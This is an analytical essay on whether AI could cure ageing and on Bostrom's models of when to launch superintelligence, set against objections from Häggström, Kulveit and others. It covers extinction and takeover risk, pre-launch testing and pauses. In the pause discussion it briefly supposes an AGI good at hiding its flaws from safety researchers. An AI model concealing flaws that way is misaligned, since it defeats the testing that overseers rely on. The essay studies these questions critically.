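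More than half of this slowdown comes from death rates among children under five. Rich countries have already prevented most deaths of young children, so they cannot repeat that gain. In Switzerland, people over 60 account for only 5% of the slowdown. The slowdown is therefore not evidence that medicine has suddenly stopped making progress in old age.

But they also undermine the idea that the twentieth century brought people halfway to escape velocity. Much of the 0.46-year gain, which looks like almost half of what people need, came from saving children. A vaccine that prevents deaths in infancy raises the average lifespan but does nothing for an 80-year-old.

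Income also affects who benefits. In 2014, American men in the top 1% of earners lived almost 15 years longer than those in the bottom 1%, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from a group that campaigns for longer lives. Kurzweil expects therapies to become cheap, as mobile phones did. He may be right in the long run, but people who are already old may die before the price falls.

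### Curing diseases or slowing ageing

Olshansky compares medicine for old people to Whac-a-Mole, in which each mole is a disease and new ones appear faster as the player gets older. A patient who survives a heart attack at 80 may die of cancer at 83.

In a simple model, each cure adds little to lifespan. If the risk of death rises by 10% with each year of age, cutting death rates at every age by a fraction *c* is equivalent to making everyone −ln(1 − *c*)/ln 1.1 years younger. Cutting them by a quarter gives three extra years, by half about seven, and by 90% only about 24.

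Olshansky's team calculated that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5% cut in deaths from all causes, which fits the model. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% cut, so the model underestimates the cut needed for women.

Slowing ageing would do much more, because it would delay all the diseases together. If a treatment halved the rate of ageing from the age of 50, the risk of death would take twice as long to rise. A 120-year-old would then have the same risk of death as an ordinary 85-year-old.

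It would also make the extra years healthier. Life expectancy for American men rose by 4.5 years between 1990 and 2016, but they spent about a quarter of the added time in poor health, according to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*.

Scientists can already slow ageing in some animals. William Mair explains in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that worms, flies and mice live longer if they eat 20% or 30% less. De Grey doubts that people would benefit as much. He argued in 2004 that such diets give long-lived species about the same number of extra months as short-lived ones, rather than the same percentage increase in lifespan.

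### AI-designed drugs and rejuvenation in 2026

AI has made it easier to find possible drugs, but few have reached patients. By October 2026, American regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that regulators expect to rule on in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputable, since its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

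Human trials are the main obstacle. Drugs go through three phases, which test safety, then signs of benefit, then effectiveness in a larger group. All three together take roughly two to seven years. By the tracker's figures, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second, and 25–30% of those pass the third, so about 6–7% get through all three. If AI doubled the pass rate in the second phase, around 13% would succeed, but each trial would still take as long.

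Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that AI-derived drugs still have problems in phase 2 trials. They cite a review that calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". A few uses have gone further, such as Moderna and Merck's phase 3 cancer trial, in which AI helps choose targets in each patient's tumour.

Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug, appeared to lower patients' biological age in an early second-phase trial for a lung disease, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial*. Researchers estimated biological age from the patients' proteins, using six "ageing clocks". But a drug can change the proteins a clock measures without making anyone live longer. Barzilai (2026), in *Healthy life extension*, therefore endorses the demand for "hard outcomes", such as longer survival,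 instead of more biomarkers.

The most direct test of rejuvenation in people is the trial of ER-100, a gene therapy from the American company Life Biosciences. The therapy uses a modified version of a method that returns adult cells to an embryo-like state. It is meant to take cells only part of the way, so that an old nerve cell works like a younger one but is still a nerve cell. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that two of the first three patients showed early signs of better vision.

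All three had glaucoma, which damages the nerve between the eye and the brain. Doctors injected the lowest dose into one of each patient's eyes, then gave them a common antibiotic that switches on the therapy's genes. After 56 days, none had suffered serious side effects, according to DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026). The trial will include up to 18 people.

Three patients are too few to show that the therapy works, since scores on vision tests vary from one visit to the next. If it works, it will be important evidence that doctors can rejuvenate human cells. Treating a whole body would be much harder. The LEV Foundation points out that younger cells would not clear away all the damage around them, and that cells rejuvenated too far could cause cancer.

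### Does a superintelligence have to follow the trend?

Advocates reply that all this evidence describes medicine developed by people, most of whom were not trying to stop ageing. Kurzweil says AI makes "the old linear models of progress" in medicine out of date. De Grey complained that Olshansky's team gave no reason to think breakthroughs against ageing were implausible. Mair agrees that past data cannot show whether anyone will break the present limit, and Olshansky's team itself wrote that these limits "are not brick walls".

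They are right that the past trend cannot rule out a cure, but it does show how much faster progress would have to become. For death rates among people in their late seventies and early eighties to fall by 10% a year, they would have to fall about seven and a half times as fast as in the 2010s. The tenfold speed-up in biology that Amodei forecasts would be enough to reach that rate if it carried over fully into treatment.

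The faster progress would also have to last. A century of progress at the pace of the 2010s would cut those death rates by about three-quarters, which by the earlier model is equivalent to being 15 years younger. If that progress happened in ten years, people would be at escape velocity for those ten years. To stay there, they would need another century's worth of progress in the next decade, and the remaining causes of death might be harder to treat.

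The reply also assumes that a lack of intelligence is holding medicine back. Kurzweil expects that by the end of the 2020s, computer simulations will provide key evidence on safety and effectiveness within hours, replacing trials that take years. Companies now run virtual trials, but KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes them as a way to improve the chances of success in human studies. Kelly's objection that scientists must test simulations against reality applies here too, since nobody yet has data on how treated people age.

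A powerful therapy would be easier to test than an ordinary drug. Suppose doctors enrolled 2,000 people aged 85 and treated half of them. About 100 of the untreated people would die within a year. If the treatment lowered the risk of death to that of 65-year-olds, only about 15 of the treated people would die, and the benefit would be obvious. But a year would be too short to show whether the effect lasts or whether the treatment causes cancer a decade later. Regulators could accept that uncertainty much more easily for 85-year-olds than for healthy 40-year-olds.

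A cure for ageing later this century is a reasonable hope if AI becomes far more capable, but Kurzweil's date of 2032 is very unlikely. A drug that starts human trials in 2027 and needs six years to complete them would not finish until 2033. Kurzweil could be right about 2032 only if most of the necessary therapies were already in trials, or if superintelligence arrived almost immediately and found a much faster way to test them.

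## Do deaths during delay justify haste?

If AI could stop people dying of old age, everyone who dies before it arrives misses the cure. Singularitarians argue that this is a reason to hurry, because each day of delay means losing the people who die that day.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky argued that delaying the Singularity until a later generation would leave humanity with the same options and condemn many people then living to certain death by old age. He wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that he was working to end death along with poverty, cruelty and every other evil. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live to see the Singularity.

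The number of people who die each day has risen with the world's population to about 170,000. That is 62 million deaths a year, or roughly 0.76% of everyone alive. A catastrophe that killed everyone would equal about 130 years of deaths at this rate. So even if AI would prevent every death, getting it a year earlier saves lives on balance only if rushing raises the risk of such a catastrophe by less than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

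Yudkowsky assumed that delay would not change humanity's options, so he did not make this comparison. Waiting only adds deaths if it cannot make the machine safer, but if researchers can use the time to reduce the danger, people have to weigh the deaths against the reduction in risk. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had been on the extropian mailing list, has made this comparison twice and reached very different answers.

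### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying very advanced technology, which could support an enormous population around other stars. He assumed about 10^13 stars in the local supercluster of galaxies and 10 billion people around each, or 10^23 people at any time. If each lives for a century, one second of delay loses about 3 × 10^13 lives, which Bostrom rounded up to 10^14. For minds running on computers, he put the loss at 10^38 lives per century of delay.

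These numbers seem to demand haste, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Stars last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts *L* years, a delay of *T* years costs about *T*/*L* of its value. Lowering the risk of extinction by Δ*p* saves Δ*p* of its value. The delay is worthwhile if

*T* < Δ*p* × *L*

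If *L* is a billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. By the same calculation, getting the technology ten years sooner does not justify even a one-in-a-hundred-million increase in risk. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace.

This argument assumes an impersonal view, which counts possible future people as well as those alive now. The 62 million deaths each year then hardly affect the decision, because possible future people far outnumber those who die. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of existing people count. Nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the main harm from delay is the deaths of people alive today.

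### Surgery or Russian roulette?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out what the person-affecting view implies. It responds partly to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Nate Soares and Yudkowsky, who no longer wants to hurry, call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds advanced AI, everyone now alive will still die of other causes.

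Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. Without the operation, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, and these risks add up until the patient dies. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many healthy years. The patient might also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

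Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, so people live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once.

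Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch, *m*₁ the risk after a successful one, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Never launching gives each person an expected *q*₀/*m*₀ years, adjusted for quality. Launching with a risk *x* of killing everyone gives (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

*x* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀)

If quality of life stays the same, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the original 40, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

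| Quality of life after launch | Highest acceptable risk, 1,400 years left | Highest acceptable risk, 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The limits are high because the model only multiplies years of life by their probabilities. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, so it counts as slightly better than a certain 40. Someone who would choose the certain 40 does not value years of life in this way.

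### How long to wait for a safer launch

In practice, people could also launch later, after more research into safety. Bostrom's second model lets the risk of catastrophe fall from *P*₀ today to *P*₀e^(−*λt*) after *t* years, where *λ* is the rate of safety progress. The average person's expected remaining life is then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *P*₀e^(−*λt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the years that follow.

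To find the best date, consider what another year of waiting does when the risk is *P*. Safety research lowers the risk by about *λP*. The year itself is also worth something, but only a fraction *m*₁ of a 1,400-year life. Against this, each person has a chance *m*₀ of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *P*. Waiting pays as long as *λP* + *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀(1 − *P*), which means as long as

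*P* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *λ*)

If *m*₀ is 1/40, *m*₁ is 1/1,400 and *λ* is 0.1 a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19%. At a risk of 50%, another year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points and loses only about 1.25 points to missed successes, so people should wait. At 10%, another year gains 1 point but loses 2.25, so they should launch.

A risk that starts at 50% takes about nine and a half years to reach 19%. Bostrom's appendix gives the same rule, solved for time:

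*t** = (1/*λ*) ln(*P*₀(*m*₀ + *λ*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁))

He reports 9.4 years for this case. His figure differs slightly because he assumes the risk falls by exactly 10% each year, which makes *λ* about 0.105. Launching after 9.4 years gives the average person about 910 more years of life, compared with 700 for launching immediately and about 670 for waiting 30 years.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for many combinations of risk and safety progress, including these:

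| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

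(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A commenter who recalculated the table found the mistake, and the formula confirms it.)

The longest waits come when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves quickly, researchers soon finish the most useful work, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting achieves little. The top row matches Yudkowsky's assumption in 2000 that delay would change nothing. In that case, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately even at a 95% risk, but not at 99%, which is above the 97% limit.

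### How fast do people die?

Bostrom divides one by the average remaining life of 40 years to get a yearly death rate of 2.5%. This rate gives the right average remaining life but puts too many deaths in the near future. About 0.76% of people actually die each year, because most people are far from old age.

This matters because the death rate at the time of the launch determines how long people should wait. With the real rate of 0.76%, they should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, rather than 19%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this takes about 20 years instead of nine. The true wait is somewhat shorter than 20 years, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but it is still well over nine.

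A more realistic death rate therefore weakens the case for haste, even if only existing people count. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, but this result depends partly on a simplification that makes waiting look deadlier than it is.

### Discounting and caution

The basic model treats a year of life a thousand years from now as equal to a year today. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40 years that people have now count as about 18, and the 1,400 years count as about 33. A successful launch then offers 1.8 times as much life instead of 35 times as much. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%.

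When people can choose the launch date, discounting matters less. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops to 6.7 years. Discounting can even favour haste if life after the launch is much better, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for it.

Bostrom then allows for people valuing extra years less when they already expect many. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them, although the average outcome is the same as not playing. In his main version, the value of a life is proportional to its discounted length raised to the power of 0.74. Doubling that length makes a life only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss becomes a bad bet. Combined with the discount and the better quality of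 life, this raises the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. The risk at launch would still be about 21%.

These adjustments change the answer by only a few years in this example, which Bostrom takes as a sign that his result is robust. But they all vary the model's numbers while keeping its assumption that a decision-maker should add up existing people's gains and losses and choose the option with the largest total. Most of his critics object to that assumption.

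### What if the cure falls short?

The model also depends on superintelligence delivering a very long life. If people would have only 60 years left after a successful launch, a 50% risk would have to fall to about 7% before launch, which would take about 20 years at the original death rate. But a million years of life would barely change the nine-year wait, because at that scale the chance of surviving until the launch matters more than how much life follows it.

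Bostrom's supporters don't have to be sure of a cure, however. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gave them 60, the average would be 194 years. Launching now would then give people more years on average than never launching, at any risk below 79%. Doubts about whether AI can stop ageing therefore weaken the argument only slightly for someone who judges by the average, but much more for someone who discounts distant years or dislikes gambling with their life.

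The outcome could also be worse than death. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that a small group could use an obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. The paper's model values a catastrophe at zero, as if people stopped existing. If people instead valued a catastrophe at minus 1,400 good years, the highest acceptable risk of one would fall from 97% to about 49%.

Other medicine could save some of the people who would die during a delay. Bostrom considers a case in which AGI already exists with a 50% risk of catastrophe, and the best pause before using it is 1.3 years. If other treatments had already cut the death rate to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 with a lower discount rate. Another commenter complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely such treatments are. Someone else suggested cryonics (freezing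 people after death in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom answered that progress in longevity medicine would be an even better reason to wait longer, but has been slow so far.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's most elaborate models divide the delay into the time before AGI exists and a pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to go much faster during the pause, because researchers could study the actual system and use it in their work. In one version, the risk falls by 5% a year before AGI. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then by 25% over the following year, and more slowly after that.

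On these figures, the first 1.3 years of the pause reduce the risk by almost half. Achieving the same reduction before AGI would take nearly 13 years. This is why Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", getting to AGI quickly and then pausing before deployment.

For example, suppose AGI would normally take ten years and the risk today is 20%. If developers could finish it immediately, the best plan in the model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. If they could not speed it up, the best pause would be only 3.6 months, because ten years of research would already have reduced the risk. The table shows the percentage of people alive today who could expect to be alive after a successful launch, first with Bostrom's death rate and then with the real one.

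| Plan | Risk at launch | Survivors if 2.5% die each year | Survivors if 0.76% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build AGI now, pause 1.3 years | 10% | 87% | 89% |
| Build AGI now, no pause | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Take ten years, pause 3.6 months | 8% | 71% | 85% |

Rushing and then pausing is the best plan at both death rates. But at the real rate, rushing without a pause is worse than taking ten years, so the advice to hurry is good only if the developer pauses at the end.

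A pause could be difficult to arrange. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind is one in which the leading developer uses its lead over rivals to take extra precautions, but he notes that nobody knows who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. Laws or an international agreement could make the pause longer, but he worries that these might be badly designed or become permanent.

The plan also depends on researchers learning far more about safety from a finished AGI than from the systems that come before it. They would certainly learn something new. But if today's models already resemble AGI closely, much of the rapid progress in safety could happen before AGI arrives, and there would be less reason to rush. If AGI is good at hiding its flaws, that progress might not happen at all.

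In another version of the model, developers don't know the risk but can test for it. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so more dangerous systems fail more often. The best policy is to launch sooner after a series of passes and later after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

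### The old, the sick and the poor

An average conceals large differences between people. In the earlier case of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left should want to launch almost immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. People in pain or poverty also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

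Many ethicists give extra weight to the interests of the worst off. Bostrom argues that this would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor are least able to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The argument depends on who counts as badly off. An 85-year-old has few years left but has already had a long life. If a life is complete at about 70, the young have the stronger claim, since a failed launch could deprive them of decades that the old have already enjoyed. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and admits that it would favour considerably longer waits.

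He rejects it on the grounds that people may think 70 years is enough only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of their remaining year for excellent health. This suggests that many old people value their remaining time highly, but it does not show that they would risk a grandchild's life to get more.

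Bostrom considers such family ties and guesses that they roughly cancel out. Grandparents may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents, as Yudkowsky did in 2000. But this covers only relatives who are already alive, and many people also hope for descendants who are not yet born.

### Future generations

The sharpest criticism came from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström was shocked that someone who had done so much to draw attention to distant generations now left them out. Bostrom says that he chose the person-affecting view only for this analysis and left the impersonal view for future work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because he thinks it lets Bostrom spread reckless advice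 while disowning it. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for what he publishes first and what he postpones.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethical view, and that philosophers can usefully study the parts one at a time. He pointed out that his earlier papers examined the impersonal view on its own. In the paper, he writes that the models alone do not support any particular policy.

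The choice of view largely decides the answer here, although studying one view at a time is normal in philosophy. The timing rule also applies to the impersonal view if *m*₀ is redefined as the yearly risk that something other than AI wipes out humanity, and *m*₁ is set to zero. If that risk is 0.1% a year and *λ* is still 0.1, people should wait until the danger from AI falls to about 1%, which takes about 39 years starting from 50%. The impersonal case depends heavily on this background risk, because a higher risk would shorten the wait.

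Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. One commenter considered a mixture in which people give up some of their own life expectancy to make future generations safer. If the extinction risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008. The longer wait would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

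People willing to give up half of their life expectancy for the sake of the future would wait at least 28 years to launch AGI in every case in Bostrom's basic table. A later launch takes away only a small part of each person's very long expected life, so a fairly modest concern for the future is enough to reverse the advice to hurry.

Whether people have such a concern is a factual question. Bostrom argued that governments spend much more on current citizens than on future ones, and often leave debts to later generations. Another commenter cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. The critic seems right, and the commenter's calculation shows that even a weak preference could matter a great deal.

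### The certain death of 97% of people

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his models could also represent the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. One reader pointed out that if an almost 97% chance that everyone dies is acceptable under the simplest model, so is killing almost 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Both choices give the same average lifespan, but nearly everyone would find the second monstrous.

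Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the average result is the same. Killing some people and saving others would also produce very unequal outcomes, while a shared gamble would leave everyone with the same result.

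These are good reasons to treat the two choices differently, but the model includes none of them. Average life expectancy leaves out things that matter morally, including who causes the deaths and who gets the benefits.

In the reader's example, the shared gamble probably kills everyone and ends humanity, while the certain killing leaves about 3% of people alive, roughly 250 million, who could have descendants. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival therefore has a reason to think the shared gamble is even worse than the monstrous alternative. The later models have the same problem, because some still recommend launching at risks of 20% or more.

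### Who decides on the operation?

A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, but developing a superintelligence would affect eight billion people at once. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out those people's preferences and imagines a social planner choosing when to develop it. People may want their children to have happy lives, or want to live in a world they understand, and life expectancy does not measure these things.

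Häggström makes a similar complaint. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question in disbelief rather than name a figure like 20% or 95%. An advocate of haste could say that people are confused about what they really want, but Häggström considers this unacceptable paternalism when a mistake would kill everyone.

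He wants informed consent instead. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he admits might be too much, so he proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

Bostrom told Kulveit that a patient who makes the final decision can still benefit from an analysis of the options. He thinks analysis can likewise inform decisions about AI, whoever ought to make them. He also expects the process that decides the outcome to be less than fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to ask which way people should try to push it. These are reasons to do the calculation, but they do not entitle a company to act on it.

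Supporters of haste can reply that delay also lacks consent. A dying patient might accept a 20% risk for the chance of a cure, and a ban would take that choice away. Häggström's majority could outvote such patients, some of whom would die as a result. But a majority that chose to wait could change its mind the following year, while nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone.

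## Is it safer to build superintelligence sooner?

In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted AI built soon both because people would die during a delay and because he thought humanity might destroy itself while waiting. If he was right, even people who care mainly about future generations should want AI soon, since those generations would never exist if humanity destroyed itself first.

### A superweapon or a superintelligence

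In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky made this argument under the heading "Solidarity". He argued that any species that lasts long enough will build minds greater than its own, whatever safeguards it adopts. The same progress gives it weapons that could wipe it out. "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence," he wrote, and people can choose only which comes first. He preferred the superintelligence because a mind can have a conscience.

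The weapon Yudkowsky feared most was nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things atom by atom. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he predicted that powerful organisations would rush to develop its military uses, try to keep it from everyone else, and then blackmail or attack their rivals. He believed the Cold War had not become a nuclear war because nuclear weapons had certain limitations, which nanoweapons would lack. He expected most people to die, and saw a significant chance that everyone would.

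He also estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody changed its pace. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, and expected AI around 2020 and uploading around 2040. Because AI was ten years behind nanotechnology, he wanted it by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He thought extra investment could close that gap, but that uploading was too far behind to catch up. In case nanotechnology arrived first anyway, he suggested planning space stations where some people could survive. He also wanted to design a crude AI in advance, to run on the very powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible.

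The plan defined failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the Solar System, so a superintelligence killing every human would not strictly count as failure. Yudkowsky called this outcome a "Shiva-Singularity" and argued that dying in the creation of something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. Few people would agree, and anyone who minds human extinction has to weigh the danger from AI against that of nanotechnological war.

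### Why not ban the weapon?

Yudkowsky ruled out the seemingly simpler option of slowing nanotechnology down. In another principle, "Nonsuppression", he asked Singularitarians not to suppress any technology, even one they expected to destroy the world.

His main argument was that if Western democracies banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. He also thought that bans would spread, because any politician who looked into nanotechnology would soon find AI and brain implants and want to regulate those too. Some enthusiasts expected AI to save the world and nanotechnology to end it, while others expected the reverse, so if each side tried to suppress the other's work, both would lose. He also did not trust himself to know which technologies were safe to stop. Nanotechnology, for example, might be needed to build an AI's computers.

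The claim about rogue states matters most because people now make it about AI. How convincing it is depends on how easily developers can hide. Yudkowsky planned to build AI with open-source volunteers, and if America banned the project, he was ready to move it to Australia or China or have programmers contribute anonymously. A law could hardly have stopped them. The companies that train leading AI models today need huge data centres full of specialised chips, which governments can find much more easily.

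### How the deadline turned out

Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, then moved his estimate earlier because of reported breakthroughs. Nobody has built the machines he feared. If the Singularity Institute had met its target, it would have taken on the risks of superintelligence to avoid a war that did not happen.

The same argument could be made about other weapons, such as engineered viruses. Bostrom's timing rule, applied to humanity's survival, shows how dangerous they would have to be for the argument to hold. If *h* is the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI and *λ* is again the rate of safety progress, people should wait until the AI risk falls to *h*/(*h* + *λ*).

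| Yearly risk from other causes | Launch when AI risk falls to (*λ* = 0.1) | If AI risk never falls (*λ* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | launch now |
| 1% | 9% | launch now |
| 5% | 33% | launch now |

In 2000 Yudkowsky thought that *h* was high and that delay would not change humanity's options, so for him *λ* was zero. If no nanotechnological war is approaching, someone who wants to hurry has to identify another large risk or argue that safety research achieves very little. Hurrying could also raise *h*, because AI that falls short of superintelligence may help people make weapons.

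### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's answer

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shared many of these fears but drew the opposite conclusion. In his April 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he compared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with nuclear weapons. Unlike a bomb, an engineered germ or a self-copying machine can multiply. Building a bomb also takes rare materials and large facilities, whereas small groups might one day need only knowledge to misuse the newer technologies.

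Joy therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which led to an international treaty. He wanted inspections to verify that countries complied, and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction.

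Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real, but argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that giving up whole fields of technology would deprive sick and poor people of the benefits, require a totalitarian government, and leave the work to the least responsible people. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on nanomachines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, together with much more spending on defences. He pointed to computer viruses, which programmers had kept under control without giving up computers.

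The history of biological weapons gives some support both to Kurzweil and to those who favour a ban. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which fits Kurzweil's argument. But most countries did give the weapons up, so the treaty probably made the world safer than an open race would have. Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses is weaker, because programmers improved their defences by learning from successive attacks, and people may not get a second chance after an attack with a self-copying weapon.

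### Which technology should come first?

Bostrom proposed a policy between these two in *Existential Risks* (2002). He called it "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, governments could pay for better vaccines before anyone can design a new virus. The aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive, so nobody has to give one up forever.

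A year later, Bostrom pointed out that this reasoning can favour building superintelligence early, because it could reduce the risk from nanotechnology, but not vice versa. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20% risk of causing extinction and superintelligence a 30% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the risk from nanotechnology, the total is 30%.

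This assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If researchers used the extra time to lower its risk to 10%, the slower order would have a total risk of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%, slightly less than the faster one. Safety research is a protective technology, so Bostrom's policy also favors speeding it up relative to the rest of AI. In practice, safety research is hard to separate from other AI research, since methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful and attract more investment.

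### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described his own reversal in a series of essays in 2008. He had at first believed that a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs the argument he used in 1997. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so people can ignore that possibility when choosing between plans. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to discover it and need a superintelligence to find it. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence might kill everyone must think either that killing everyone is right, or that nothing is right, in which case building it cannot be wrong.

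He had assumed that what people mean by "right" is whatever logic would compel any mind to do. But a machine might find no such logic and kill everyone anyway. People would object to this even if they couldn't prove to the machine that it was wrong.

According to *Raised in Technophilia*, Eliezer Yudkowsky first noticed in 1997 or 1998 that humanity was at risk. Other enthusiasts were claiming at the time that defence against nanoweapons would be easy. He decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, so he kept his plan to go at full speed "but now, with a different reason". His dates may be wrong, since he had already told Tim Freeman in November 1996 that the world might not last long enough for a slower path. He admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is unsure of the order of events and can't bear to reread his old writing.

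Yudkowsky's next doubt came in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls realising that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, was presumably one of them. So Yudkowsky began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality, which he called "Friendly AI".

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he writes that this should have made him reconsider everything, because his whole strategy assumed that any step towards superintelligence was good. He dropped the idea of a huge open-source project, but he still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money, and he repeated his old arguments that governments cannot ban technologies. Because he admitted his mistake a little at a time, he could repair the plan after each admission.

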